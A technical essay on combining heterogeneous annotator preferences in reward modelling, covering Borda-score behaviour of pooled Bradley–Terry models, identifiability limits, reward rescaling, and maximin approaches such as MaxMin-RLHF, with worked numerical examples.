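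The proof is short. Fix one prompt, and suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons and draws both responses in each pair at random from the same set of candidates. Let q(z) be the probability of drawing z, and let P(y over z) be the share of choices between y and z that go to y. Write σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) for the Bradley–Terry probability at a reward difference of d. Suppose also that each response has its own reward, which the developer can adjust without affecting the others. Raising r(y) slightly then changes the average penalty at a rate proportional to

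Σ_z q(z) · [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)].

The bracket is the predicted win rate of y against z minus the actual one. At the best fit no small change helps, so the sum is zero, and

Borda(y) = Σ_z q(z) · P(y over z) = Σ_z q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The right-hand side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

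The argument works whether or not the annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. But it needs a separate adjustable reward for every response, which a neural network doesn't have, so real reward models follow the Borda order only approximately. Direct preference optimisation has the same tendency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, direct preference optimisation increases a response's probability by a larger factor when its Borda score is higher.

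### A limit on each person's influence

When comparisons are pooled, Ana's preference counts as a probability, which can't exceed 100%. She contributes 45 percentage points for A, measured from an even split, and the other three contribute 20 points each for B, for a total of 60. Even if she always chose A, she would contribute only 50 points, and B would still win. When reward differences are summed instead, hers can grow without limit. If she chose A 99% of the time, her reward difference would outweigh those of five people like Ben.

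Consistency still matters below that limit. If Ben, Carla and Dev got tired and picked B only 60% of the time, A would win 54% of the comparisons. For small reward differences, σ(d) is close to ½ + d/4, so when everyone is almost indifferent, pooling gives nearly the same answer as adding up learned rewards. When everyone is almost certain, it comes close to a headcount. (Strictly, it counts comparisons, so someone who judges 1,000 pairs has ten times the influence of someone who judges 100.)

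Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the differences in features between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled weights are proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is their probability of choosing one response. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for a 95% preference. Its average shrinks as a person's weights grow, but it also multiplies those larger weights, so the person's influence levels off. With a single feature and a standard normal distribution, people whose weights are 1, 10 and 100 contribute about 0.21, 0.39 and 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that people who are nearly certain are ignored.

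Such a limit helps if Ana is merely more consistent than the others, but does harm if she cares far more than they do. We can't tell from her comparisons which is true, so a developer could reasonably use the limit to guard against a wrong assumption about noise.

Pooling replaces the assumption that a unit of utility is equal across people with the assumption that a percentage point of choice probability counts the same for everyone and at every point on the scale. Moving from 50% to 60% then matters as much as moving from 85% to 95%, although the second step is three times as large in learned reward.

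One consequence is that the pooled model favours compromise. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, the second gives them 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the pooled model ranks them first. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that Borda's rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

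### The alternatives as a yardstick

A Borda score also depends on which alternatives the developer happens to sample. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common types of user:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type's reward | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type's reward | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Y has the highest average and narrowly beats X in direct comparisons, winning 50.2% of the time. But X does better against Z, winning 57.5% of the time to Y's 52.0%. If X and Y appear equally often, Y has the higher Borda score when Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and X has the higher score when Z makes up 4%. The order changes even though everyone's preferences stay the same and nobody is proposing to use Z.

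Developers usually sample candidates from a language model, which may produce the same answer in many different wordings. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of near-duplicates can reflect the sampling process as much as anyone's preferences. In this example, a few extra paraphrases of Z would make X win. A developer who treats the pooled ranking as a fair summary of what people want must therefore also treat the sampled alternatives as a fair basis for measuring it.

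The amount of noise matters too, even if it is the same for everyone. When all three responses appear equally often, X has the higher Borda score at a noise scale of 1, but Y does at a noise scale of 2. By contrast, doubling everyone's noise scale would halve each person's learned rewards and leave the order of the sums unchanged.

Shirali and colleagues tested how common this sensitivity is using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards for the answer options from the answers of different political groups. Changing how often each option served as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. The problem therefore doesn't require contrived rewards, but these figures are weak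 evidence about chatbot data. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, for example, the options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely", and people were describing their own plans instead of choosing something for everyone.

### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Suppose a developer wants the response with the highest average utility rather than the one with the highest Borda score, and everyone has a noise scale of 1, so the average is meaningful. The developer may still be unable to find that response if the data don't record which comparisons came from the same person.

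Consider two populations choosing between X and Y, the second adapted from an example by Aouad and colleagues:

| | Utility of X minus utility of Y | Share of choices for X | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 0.055 for everyone | 51.4% | 0.055 |
| Second population | 1 for 70% of people, −5 for 30% | 51.4% | −0.8 |

With one comparison per person, the two populations produce identical data, but X has the higher average utility in the first and Y has it in the second. Making the 30% dislike X even more would barely change the data, because they already pick it less than 1% of the time. The share for X would never fall below 51.2%, so a pooled model would keep choosing X however much they stood to lose. (The loss of average utility from such mistakes is what Gölz and colleagues call distortion.)

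Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two responses and two types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. Their proof covers any continuous function from reward differences to choice probabilities, including the Bradley–Terry formula, but assumes that every type shares the same function. The result therefore doesn't depend on differences in noise, and it may be impossible to learn people's average reward from the data even when their rewards are already in a common unit.

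Anonymous comparisons can also hide disagreement. Suppose half of a population values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Every pair then splits evenly, so the pooled model gives all three the same reward. This is correct for averages, since each response averages 0.5. But the data would look the same if everyone were indifferent, or if the two halves cared ten times as much. If the values were comparable as levels, maximin would favour B, which gives everyone 0.5, but the pooled data contain no sign of this. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) treats this ambiguity as basic and examines whether split choices come from lasting differences between people, from people with no preference who had to pick something, or from both.

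There is an exception if rewards are weighted sums of known features. When two responses are almost identical, everyone's reward difference is close to zero, where choice probabilities rise in proportion to reward. The share choosing X then differs from 50% by about a quarter of the average difference. Aouad and colleagues cite econometrics work showing that enough such comparisons identify the average weights. If X and Y were a hundred times more alike, the differences in the second population would shrink to 0.01 and −0.05. X would correctly lose, winning 49.8% of comparisons, but a developer would need roughly 250,000 comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. The method also assumes that noise stays the same when people compare nearly identical texts, which is doubtful.

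### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that people's utility differences lie symmetrically around the average. Suppose X and Y have the same average utility. Then for each person who prefers X by some amount, someone else prefers Y by the same amount. The two people's probabilities of choosing X add up to 1, so the population splits evenly. Raising everyone's utility for X would push X's share of choices above half. So X wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when it has the higher average utility.

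A pooled Bradley–Terry model can get the order wrong even in this case, because it is also fitted to how far each win rate is from 50%, which depends on how much people disagree about the pair. The sign estimator ignores that distance and finds rewards that put the chosen response above the rejected one in as many comparisons as possible. This recovers the order of the average utilities but not the gaps between them. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, it recovers the relative sizes of the average weights but not their overall scale. The estimate improves slowly, since halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

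To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people, based on each person's answers to a long survey, and estimate how likely each was to prefer one chatbot response to another. They treated the log-odds as differences in utility. The pooled model ranked about 12% of the 43,834 pairs differently from the average utility, and the sign estimator about 8%, even though the simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted users into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each. The experiment can't show that the average was a good target. If some simulated people had large log-odds only because they were more consistent, the "true" average already gave them extra weight.

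Symmetry is a strong assumption because it means the average person and the median person prefer the same option in every pair. This rules out minorities that care strongly enough to change which option has the higher average reward, and such minorities are the main reason to prefer an average to a vote. The four-annotator example isn't symmetric, since Ana's reward difference is 2.84 above the average and the others' are each 0.95 below it. The sign estimator would choose B, as the pooled model does, although A has the higher average reward.

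The model's assumption of equal noise isn't necessary if, among people with each noise scale, preferences are distributed symmetrically around the same average. The population then still splits evenly when the averages tie. The argument fails when noise is correlated with taste, for instance if people who prefer long answers also read more carefully.

### Asking each person for more

A developer who doesn't want to assume symmetry can collect more comparisons from each person. If everyone judges the same pair twice, the developer can tell the two populations in the earlier table apart. In the first, 26% of people choose X both times. In the second, 37% do, because the people who pick X once tend to be the ones who prefer it.

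Shirali and colleagues use this kind of information to improve direct preference optimisation. From pairs of judgements by the same person, they estimate how much reward differences vary between people, and they correct the training formula for that variation. The correction is only approximate, and two judgements per person don't always reveal which option has the higher average reward. Suppose 20% of people in one population pick X 90% of the time and the other 80% pick it 40% of the time. In a second population, 20% pick X 10% of the time and 80% pick it 60% of the time. If everyone chooses twice, 29% of people in both populations choose X twice, 29% choose Y twice and 42% choose each once. But the average reward difference is 0.115 in favour of X in the first population and in favour of Y in the second.

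A third judgement separates these two populations, since 19.7% of the first choose X all three times, compared with 17.3% of the second. However, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that for any fixed number of repetitions, there are two other populations that look identical but have opposite rankings. The number of repetitions needed grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the developer wants to detect. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repetitions.

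One of their methods scores each person as H_w − H_(d−w), where w is the number of times the person chose X in d judgements, H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and H_0 = 0. With three judgements, someone who always chooses X scores 1.83 and someone who chooses it twice scores 0.5. The average score in the first population is 0.008 with three judgements per person and 0.079 with ten, approaching the true value of 0.115.

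Aiyer and Shao assume that everyone has the same known noise scale and that repeated judgements are independent. But annotators may remember their earlier answers, and someone who simply repeats them will look certain and get the highest possible score. The method can also rarely be used on existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeated judgements of one pair.

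Another option is to show people three responses instead of two. In the population with opposite preferences over A, B and C, people would choose B 30.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. If they cared ten times as much, B's share would fall to 0.7%. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) applies a theorem from econometrics to show that a single choice among three options from each of infinitely many people can identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features, enough variety in those features, and options assigned without regard to people's tastes. It also assumes that everyone's errors are the same size.

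Many varied pairwise choices from each person would also work, but the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, and the reward model in Aouad and colleagues' experiment had 2,880 features.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who each made one choice. The users had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. For the two opposite types, models trained on pairs predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy, and models trained on triples reached 58% for both. Models trained with the types known reached 76% and 77%. Much of what is identifiable in theory therefore remained hard to learn.

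Response times might make up for having only one comparison per person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate, from anonymous data, the average speed v in the drift-diffusion model. The drawback, as described earlier, is that v partly reflects how quickly people read.

Finally, the developer could collect judgements of every pair from every type of person. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation can then learn the average reward by training only on the cases where everyone agrees. If each of the four annotators judges the pair once, all four choose A with probability 0.95 × 0.3³ = 2.6%, and all four choose B with probability 0.05 × 0.7³ = 1.7%. The log-odds of A among the unanimous cases are 0.40, which equals the sum of the four reward differences. But the developer has to discard the other 96% of the data.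 Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no training formula of this direct kind that uses the disagreements is guaranteed to find the best policy for the average reward.

Ana's consistency counts in full here, as it does in the sum, so the choice of A again depends on the four annotators being about equally noisy.

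## Can rescaling give every person equal weight?

When a developer adds up learned rewards, Ana may outweigh the others just because she chooses more consistently. A common remedy is to rescale each person's rewards first. The developer picks a measure N of how spread out a person's rewards are, and ranks responses by

Σ r_i(y) / N(r_i).

If doubling someone's rewards doubles N, and adding a constant leaves N unchanged, the noise scale cancels. The rescaled reward r_i / N(r_i) then equals u_i / N(u_i) plus a constant, so the developer gets the same ranking whether Ben's noise scale is 1 or 2, as long as it is the same for every pair he judges. Rescaling each person's utilities before averaging them is an established and common practice in conjoint analysis, where market researchers infer from people's choices how much they value each feature of a product.

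The earlier result was that dictatorships are the only possible rules when each person's zero and unit can be set freely. Rescaling avoids this result because N also depends on responses other than the two being ranked.

With only two responses, rescaling turns the sum into a vote. The four annotators' reward differences all become the same size, so B beats A by three to one, however consistent Ana is. With more responses, the winner can depend on how the developer measures spread.

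### Dividing by the range

The best-known method subtracts each person's lowest reward and divides by the distance from lowest to highest:

(r_i(y) − min r_i) / (max r_i − min r_i).

Each person's worst response then scores 0 and their best scores 1. Adding up these scores is called relative utilitarianism. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, for people who rank gambles as well as guaranteed outcomes. They explain that the main change was to let the group's ranking depend on how strong people's preferences are.

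Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give a derivation that is easier to follow. They define Ana's score for a response by a gamble. If she is indifferent between response B for certain and a 70% chance of her best response with a 30% chance of her worst, B scores 0.7. They then use John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities if individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility and society respects unanimous preferences. The theorem does not determine the weights, so Karni and Weymark add an impartiality axiom. It requires society to be indifferent between two options when two people disagree about them, their differences in score are equally large, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ana gains d and Ben loses d, their weights must satisfy w_Ana · d − w_Ben · d = 0, so the weights are equal.

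The axiom produces equal weights only because the scores are already scaled so that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their method treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not", and they defend this as an ethical principle, not a factual claim.

Their argument also doesn't carry over directly to learned rewards, which are inferred from noisy choices between responses instead of choices between gambles. A reward learned from Ana's choices might place B halfway between her worst and best responses, while her dislike of risk makes her demand a 90% chance of the best one before she'd trade B for a gamble between those two. The difference matters because a policy is a gamble over responses.

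A more practical reason for rescaling, listed in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is to stop people from gaining influence by exaggerating. An annotator who pretends to be certain about everything gets larger learned rewards. Dividing by the range cancels this exaggeration if it is uniform, but it doesn't stop more selective lies. If Ana's true scores for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, she can pretend that B is as bad as C, which increases her influence on the choice between A and B tenfold. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that every normalisation that respects unanimity and doesn't make someone a dictator is vulnerable to lying.

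### Three measures of spread, three results

Suppose there are ten responses, and Ana and Ben have equal noise scales. Ana values response A at 1 and the other nine at 0. Ben values five responses, including B but not A, at 1 and the other five at 0.

| Rewards divided by | Ana's divisor | Ben's divisor | Ana's gain from A | Ben's gain from B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
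| Standard deviation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 2 | A |
| Highest minus average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 2 | B |

Ana's average is 0.1, so the variance of her rewards is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and the standard deviation is 0.3. Ben's rewards are all 0.5 away from his average, so his standard deviation is 0.5.

Each method rests on a reasonable interpretation of equal weight. Dividing by the range assumes that getting one's best response instead of one's worst matters equally to everyone. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalising variance most plausibly gives everyone "equal say". One way to understand this is that if people's rewards are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of their variances, so each person contributes the same share. With variance equalised, someone who cares about a single response has a stronger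 claim to it than someone who would be happy with any of five.

The last method, which *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* calls max-mean normalisation, equalises what each person would gain by choosing the response instead of getting one at random. Ana would gain 0.9 and Ben only 0.5, since a random response already suits him half the time. Equalising these gains scales Ben's rewards up more than Ana's, so his preference for B counts for more.

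Ana's and Ben's choices don't show which of these gives them equal weight. A developer who rescales no longer has to assume that noise scales are equal, but has to choose one of these interpretations instead.

### Which responses are in the set

All three divisors depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose a language model produces five paraphrases of A, and both people value each one as much as A. Ana now likes 6 of the 15 responses and Ben still likes 5. Their standard deviations become 0.49 and 0.47, so Ana's gain from A falls to 2.04 while Ben's gain from B rises to 2.12, and adding paraphrases of A has made B win.

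Adding near-copies doesn't change a person's range, and neither does removing responses that are nobody's best or worst, but adding one extreme response can. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with the objection that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding options that are worse than another option for everyone. Suppose we add a response C to the original ten, which Ana values at −1 and Ben at 0. Both prefer B to C, but C widens Ana's range to 2. Switching from B to A now improves her rescaled score by only 0.5, while Ben still loses 1, so B wins where A and B were previously tied.

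The range may not exist over all possible texts, because however bad a response is, someone could probably write a worse one. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) makes the same point about income, which has no upper limit and therefore no best outcome. It proposes setting the unit at the poverty line instead, by assuming that a small increase in consumption is worth the same to everyone there. Responses have no obvious equivalent of consumption or a poverty line.

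In practice, the range has to come from a sample of responses, so the sample's size affects people's weights. Suppose Ana's and Ben's rewards have the same standard deviation, but hers follow a bell curve and his are spread evenly between two limits. Her range is on average 9% larger than his in samples of 10 responses and 48% larger in samples of 100, because a bigger sample includes more of her extreme rewards while his can't go beyond the limits. Dividing each person's rewards by their range therefore gives her about 0.92 of his weight with 10 responses and 0.68 with 100.

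Engineers already use sampled ranges and standard deviations to rescale scores from different objectives or scoring models before combining them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 across the options sampled for one request. *DARC* (2026) standardises the outputs of several reward models separately for each prompt, because the models' zeros and units can differ.

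If a developer rescaled people's rewards this way for each prompt, it would also erase differences in how much a person cares about each prompt. Suppose Ana's rewards span 4 points on a medical question and 0.02 points on a greeting. After rescaling, both span 1 point, so her faint preference between greetings counts as much as her strong preference about medical advice. A developer can avoid this by using one divisor per person for all prompts, but that divisor depends on which prompts are in the dataset.

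### Scaling up weak preferences

The same thing happens between people. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally noisy, and the difference between the best and worst responses is worth 10 to Ana and 0.1 to Ben. Dividing each person's rewards by their range makes both differences equal to 1. If Ben prefers a different response from Ana, his preference can then block her best one, even though the choice hardly matters to him.

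Fleurbaey and Zuber recall a similar objection by Luce and Raiffa, who imagined a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over $1. Relative utilitarianism treats the dollar as equally important to both. Its defenders reply that it treats people's best options as equivalent because that is fair, without any claim about how much people enjoy them. This position is coherent and resembles the case for giving everyone one vote. But a developer who adopts it can't also claim to maximise total utility unless people's stakes are about equal.

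Rescaling learned rewards also magnifies some differences that are only statistical errors. Suppose Dev is indifferent between two responses and picks at random in 100 comparisons. His fitted difference will typically be about 0.2, with its direction set by chance. In a sum of unscaled rewards, this counts for about one-fifteenth as much as Ana's difference of 2.94, but after rescaling it counts for exactly as much. The developer could leave out anyone whose fitted differences might be due to chance, but this would also exclude people who care but choose inconsistently.

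### Dividing by the length of the parameter vector

Many personalised reward models give each person a list of weights w_i on shared features φ, so that r_i(y) = w_i · φ(y). A developer can then rescale the weights instead of the rewards. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales non-negative weights in two ways. One makes the weights add up to 1, and the other makes their Euclidean length, √(Σ w²), equal to 1. For one person, the choice is harmless because both rank all outcomes the same way.

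Scaling each person's weights to sum to 1 can favor a different response than scaling each weight vector to length 1 when we add scores across people. Suppose Ana cares only about accuracy, and Ben cares equally about accuracy and brevity. Response A scores 1 point higher than response B on accuracy and 2.6 points lower on brevity. Under either scaling, Ana gains 1 from A relative to B. If Ben's weights sum to 1, they are 0.5 each and he loses 0.8, so A has the higher total. If his weight vector has length 1, the weights are about 0.71 each and he loses 1.13, so B has the higher total.

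Both versions also depend on the units of the features. Suppose another annotator, Carla, cares only about brevity, and the developer starts measuring it in tens of words instead of hundreds, which makes the numbers for brevity ten times as large. Refitting the model would divide Carla's weight by ten and leave her rewards unchanged, but rescaling sets the weight back to 1 and makes her rewards ten times as large. When a neural network learns the features, their units are by-products of training. The Euclidean length of a person's weights is proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, by the same factor for everyone, if the features are uncorrelated and vary equally across responses. Otherwise, people who care about features that vary a lot have more influence.

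Rescaling a single set of weights for the whole population doesn't change which response ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues measure the error of their sign estimator by the angle between the estimated and true average weights, which ignores length. The angle was 41°, compared with 63° for the pooled model. But rescaling each person's weights before averaging them can change the direction of the average and therefore the ranking.

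### Replacing rewards with choice probabilities

A developer can also replace each reward with the probability that the person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Poddar and colleagues (2024) did this in variational preference learning, which infers a user's type z from a few of that user's comparisons and fits a reward that depends on the type. They then trained a single policy that takes the type as an input, so it could pursue different goals for different users.

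They rescaled because the fitted rewards differed so much in size between types. Their example, that rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as rewards of 50 and 0, only moves the zero and leaves the gap between the rewards unchanged. A more likely cause is that their simulated users in a navigation task always preferred whichever position was closer to their goal. When an annotator always chooses consistently, the details of training determine the size of the fitted differences.

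They replaced the reward for a position s with

average over s′ of P(s over s′ | z),

where s′ ranges over positions sampled from the data. These values lie between 0 and 1 for every type. In a simulated maze with goals that depended on the user, this gave a higher success rate than the unscaled rewards and the two other methods they tried. One alternative, dividing each type's rewards by their mean, was "catastrophic". An arbitrary zero probably contributed to this. Rewards of 1, −1 and −3 have a mean of −1, so dividing by the mean reverses their order.

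In a task where a robot arm placed a box, dividing all rewards by the largest one worked about as well as using probabilities. Tasks that only required the robot to pick the highest-scoring location didn't need rescaling, because only the order of the rewards mattered. The experiments with language models tested how well the fitted rewards predicted preferences but didn't train policies on them. The evidence for rescaling therefore comes from simulated control tasks, where success meant reaching the current user's goal. These tasks required no compromise between users, so they can't show whether the method gives people equal weight.

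A person's average choice probability for a response is their own Borda score for it, so adding these up across people ranks responses by the population's Borda score. If everyone supplies equally many comparisons, this is essentially the ranking the developer would get from a single pooled model that ignores who made each choice, without fitting a separate reward for each person.

As in the pooled model, people's influence is limited but not equal. Someone who picks A over B 95% of the time has a gap of 90 percentage points between the two responses, and someone who picks A 60% of the time has a gap of 20. The ratio is 4.5, compared with 7.3 for their learned rewards. Unlike the other methods, this one still gives little weight to a nearly indifferent person, but it also gives little weight to someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly.

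Some later personalised models restrict people's weights but don't convert rewards into probabilities. LoRe (2025) fits a set of shared reward functions and gives each user non-negative weights on them that add up to 1. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on LoRe but allows negative weights, so that a user can dislike what others like. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) keeps both of LoRe's restrictions and uses the weighted combination directly as the user's reward.

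Making each person's weights add up to 1 doesn't give people equal influence. Suppose one shared reward function scores a formal answer 4 points above a casual one, and another scores the casual answer 4 points higher. Ana picks the formal answer 98% of the time, so a standard Bradley–Terry fit gives her weights of 1 and 0, for a reward difference of 4. Ben picks it 60% of the time and gets weights of about 0.55 and 0.45, for a difference of 0.4. Adding their rewards would make Ana's preference count ten times as much as Ben's. If Ben likes formal answers as much as Ana does but chooses carelessly, his weights wrongly reflect a taste for casual answers.

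The usual tests of these models can't detect this. Lee and colleagues mainly report how often the preferred response gets the higher reward, and multiplying all of one user's rewards by ten would leave that figure unchanged.

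## What does maximising the worst-off group's reward presuppose?

The methods so far add up rewards, rescaled rewards or choice probabilities across people. A developer who wants to protect minorities can instead use maximin, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. As Ana and Ben's example showed, maximin requires the zero points of different people's rewards to represent the same level, but preference comparisons leave each group's zero point arbitrary.

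### How the zero sets the policy

Suppose group 1 values response A at 2 and response B at 0, while group 2 values A at 0 and B at 1. Members of group 1 then pick A 88% of the time, and members of group 2 pick B 73% of the time. If a policy produces A with probability p and B otherwise, the average reward is 2p for group 1 and 1 − p for group 2. Raising p increases group 1's average and decreases group 2's, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both groups get 2/3.

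Adding a constant c to both of group 2's rewards doesn't change the predicted choices, but the averages are then equal when 2p = 1 − p + c, which gives p = (1 + c)/3.

| c | Group 2's rewards for A and B | Probability of A under maximin | The same, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 and 0 | 0% | 27% |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 100% | 88% |

The choice data fit all these values of c equally well, but the maximin policy depends on c and can be any policy from "never A" to "always A". The sum, 1 + p + c, is highest at p = 1 whatever c is.

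The last column includes the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy, with λ = 1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often. When c = 2, the developer gets the same policy as by training for group 1 alone, and when c = −1, the same policy as by training for group 2 alone. The penalised maximin policy is always the best policy for some weighted average of the groups' rewards that gives weight only to the worst-off groups. Group 1's weight in the four rows is 0, 0.10, 0.56 and 1, so a developer who chooses a zero also chooses how much each group counts.

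Aligning the zeros wouldn't be enough, because a policy mixes responses and maximin compares the groups' average rewards, which also depend on the units. Suppose group 2's members become twice as consistent, which doubles their learned rewards. If the zero is at each group's worst response, as in the original figures, the probability of A rises from 33% to 50%, so group 2 gets its favourite less often. If the zero is at each group's best response, so that group 1 has 0 and −2 and group 2 starts with −1 and 0, the probability of A falls from 67% to 50%, so group 2 gets its favourite more often.

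### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, introduced maximin to preference training because they thought a single reward model would poorly reflect minorities' preferences. In one test, a single model predicted the choices of two groups of equal size with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%.

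The method starts by sorting annotators into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to all the annotator's choices. The developer then refits each reward model to its members' choices, reassigns the annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

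The developer next trains the policy in small updates. Before each update, the developer calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and finds the group with the lowest. The update adjusts the policy to raise that group's reward, subject to the usual penalty.

The zeros affect which group has the lowest reward, but not how the annotators are sorted, because sorting uses only differences in reward. If the policy in the two-group example starts with an even split, group 1's average is 1 and group 2's is 0.5 + c. With c = 0, the first update favours group 2. With c = 2, group 1 has the lowest reward at every update, so maximin ignores group 2's preferences throughout training, even if group 2 is the minority that the developer wanted to protect.

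The result also depends on the number of groups. If everyone is in one group, the method reduces to ordinary training on a single reward model. If each person is a separate group, a single unusual annotator can determine the policy. With any number in between, a group's average can hide members who do badly.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't state a common zero for the groups in the main text or the appendix. Their proofs assume that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features with no constant added, so every group's reward is zero for a response whose features are all 0. Which response that is depends on how the developer codes the features. Suppose there is one feature, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Weights of 2 for group 1 and −1 for group 2 reproduce the groups' choices, and maximin never produces A. If the developer codes the same feature as 0 for A and 1 for B, the weights become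 −2 and 1. The predicted choices are the same, but maximin now always produces A.

When a neural network learns the features, nobody chooses how they are coded. Adding a constant term to the reward model wouldn't help, because fitting the comparisons doesn't move it from its starting value.

The choice of zero doesn't affect their theorem about single reward models, where they measure a group's loss as the gap between its reward under the policy trained for it alone and its reward under the actual policy. A constant added to the group's rewards cancels out of this gap, but it doesn't cancel when the training method compares one group's reward with another's.

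### What the win rates measure

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the annotators from a one-sentence description of each group's taste. In the first pair of groups, one wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The sorting step put every simulated annotator in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged, from each group's point of view, whether the trained model's answers to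 50 prompts were better than the original model's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, equal groups | Single reward model, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple / expert | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| Concise / informative | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

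The middle column is the fairer comparison because MaxMin-RLHF learned from groups of equal size, although the contrast with the last column is more striking. Compared with the middle column, MaxMin-RLHF gained 8 points for the group that wanted expert answers and between 0.8 and 2.9 points for the other five. If each figure rests on one comparison per prompt, its standard error is about 7 points, and most of these gains could be due to chance.

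Each win rate compares two models from one group's point of view, so it doesn't depend on where either group's reward scale has its zero. The win rates of 57.5% and 60.0% are evidence that both groups, as GPT-4 simulated them, tended to prefer the trained model to the original. They don't show that training used the rewards of the group that was actually worse off. A single answer can hardly be both easy for a child and intelligible only to a specialist, so part of the improvement probably came from qualities both groups valued. Training with a different constant added to one reward model's scores might have produced the same kind of improvement.

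A developer could test this by adding 1 to one group's rewards, retraining the policy, and checking whether the win rates change. Chakraborty and colleagues don't report a test like this.

### When the worst-off group is small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, accept maximin as the goal but criticise how MaxMin-RLHF estimates rewards. MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model to each group, so a small group's model is trained on very little data. In a version of the film-review experiment, they found that a minority had to make up about 20% of the annotators before it did roughly as well as the majority.

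Their alternative learns a set of shared traits from everyone's choices. Each group then gets its own weights on these traits, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Because the traits are shared, a small group benefits from what the model learned about them from larger groups. They tested this on school mathematics problems, with a simulated majority that mainly wanted short answers and a minority that mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step reasoning. Both groups also cared about correctness. The table shows how the resulting answers scored on the minority's true reward.

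| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
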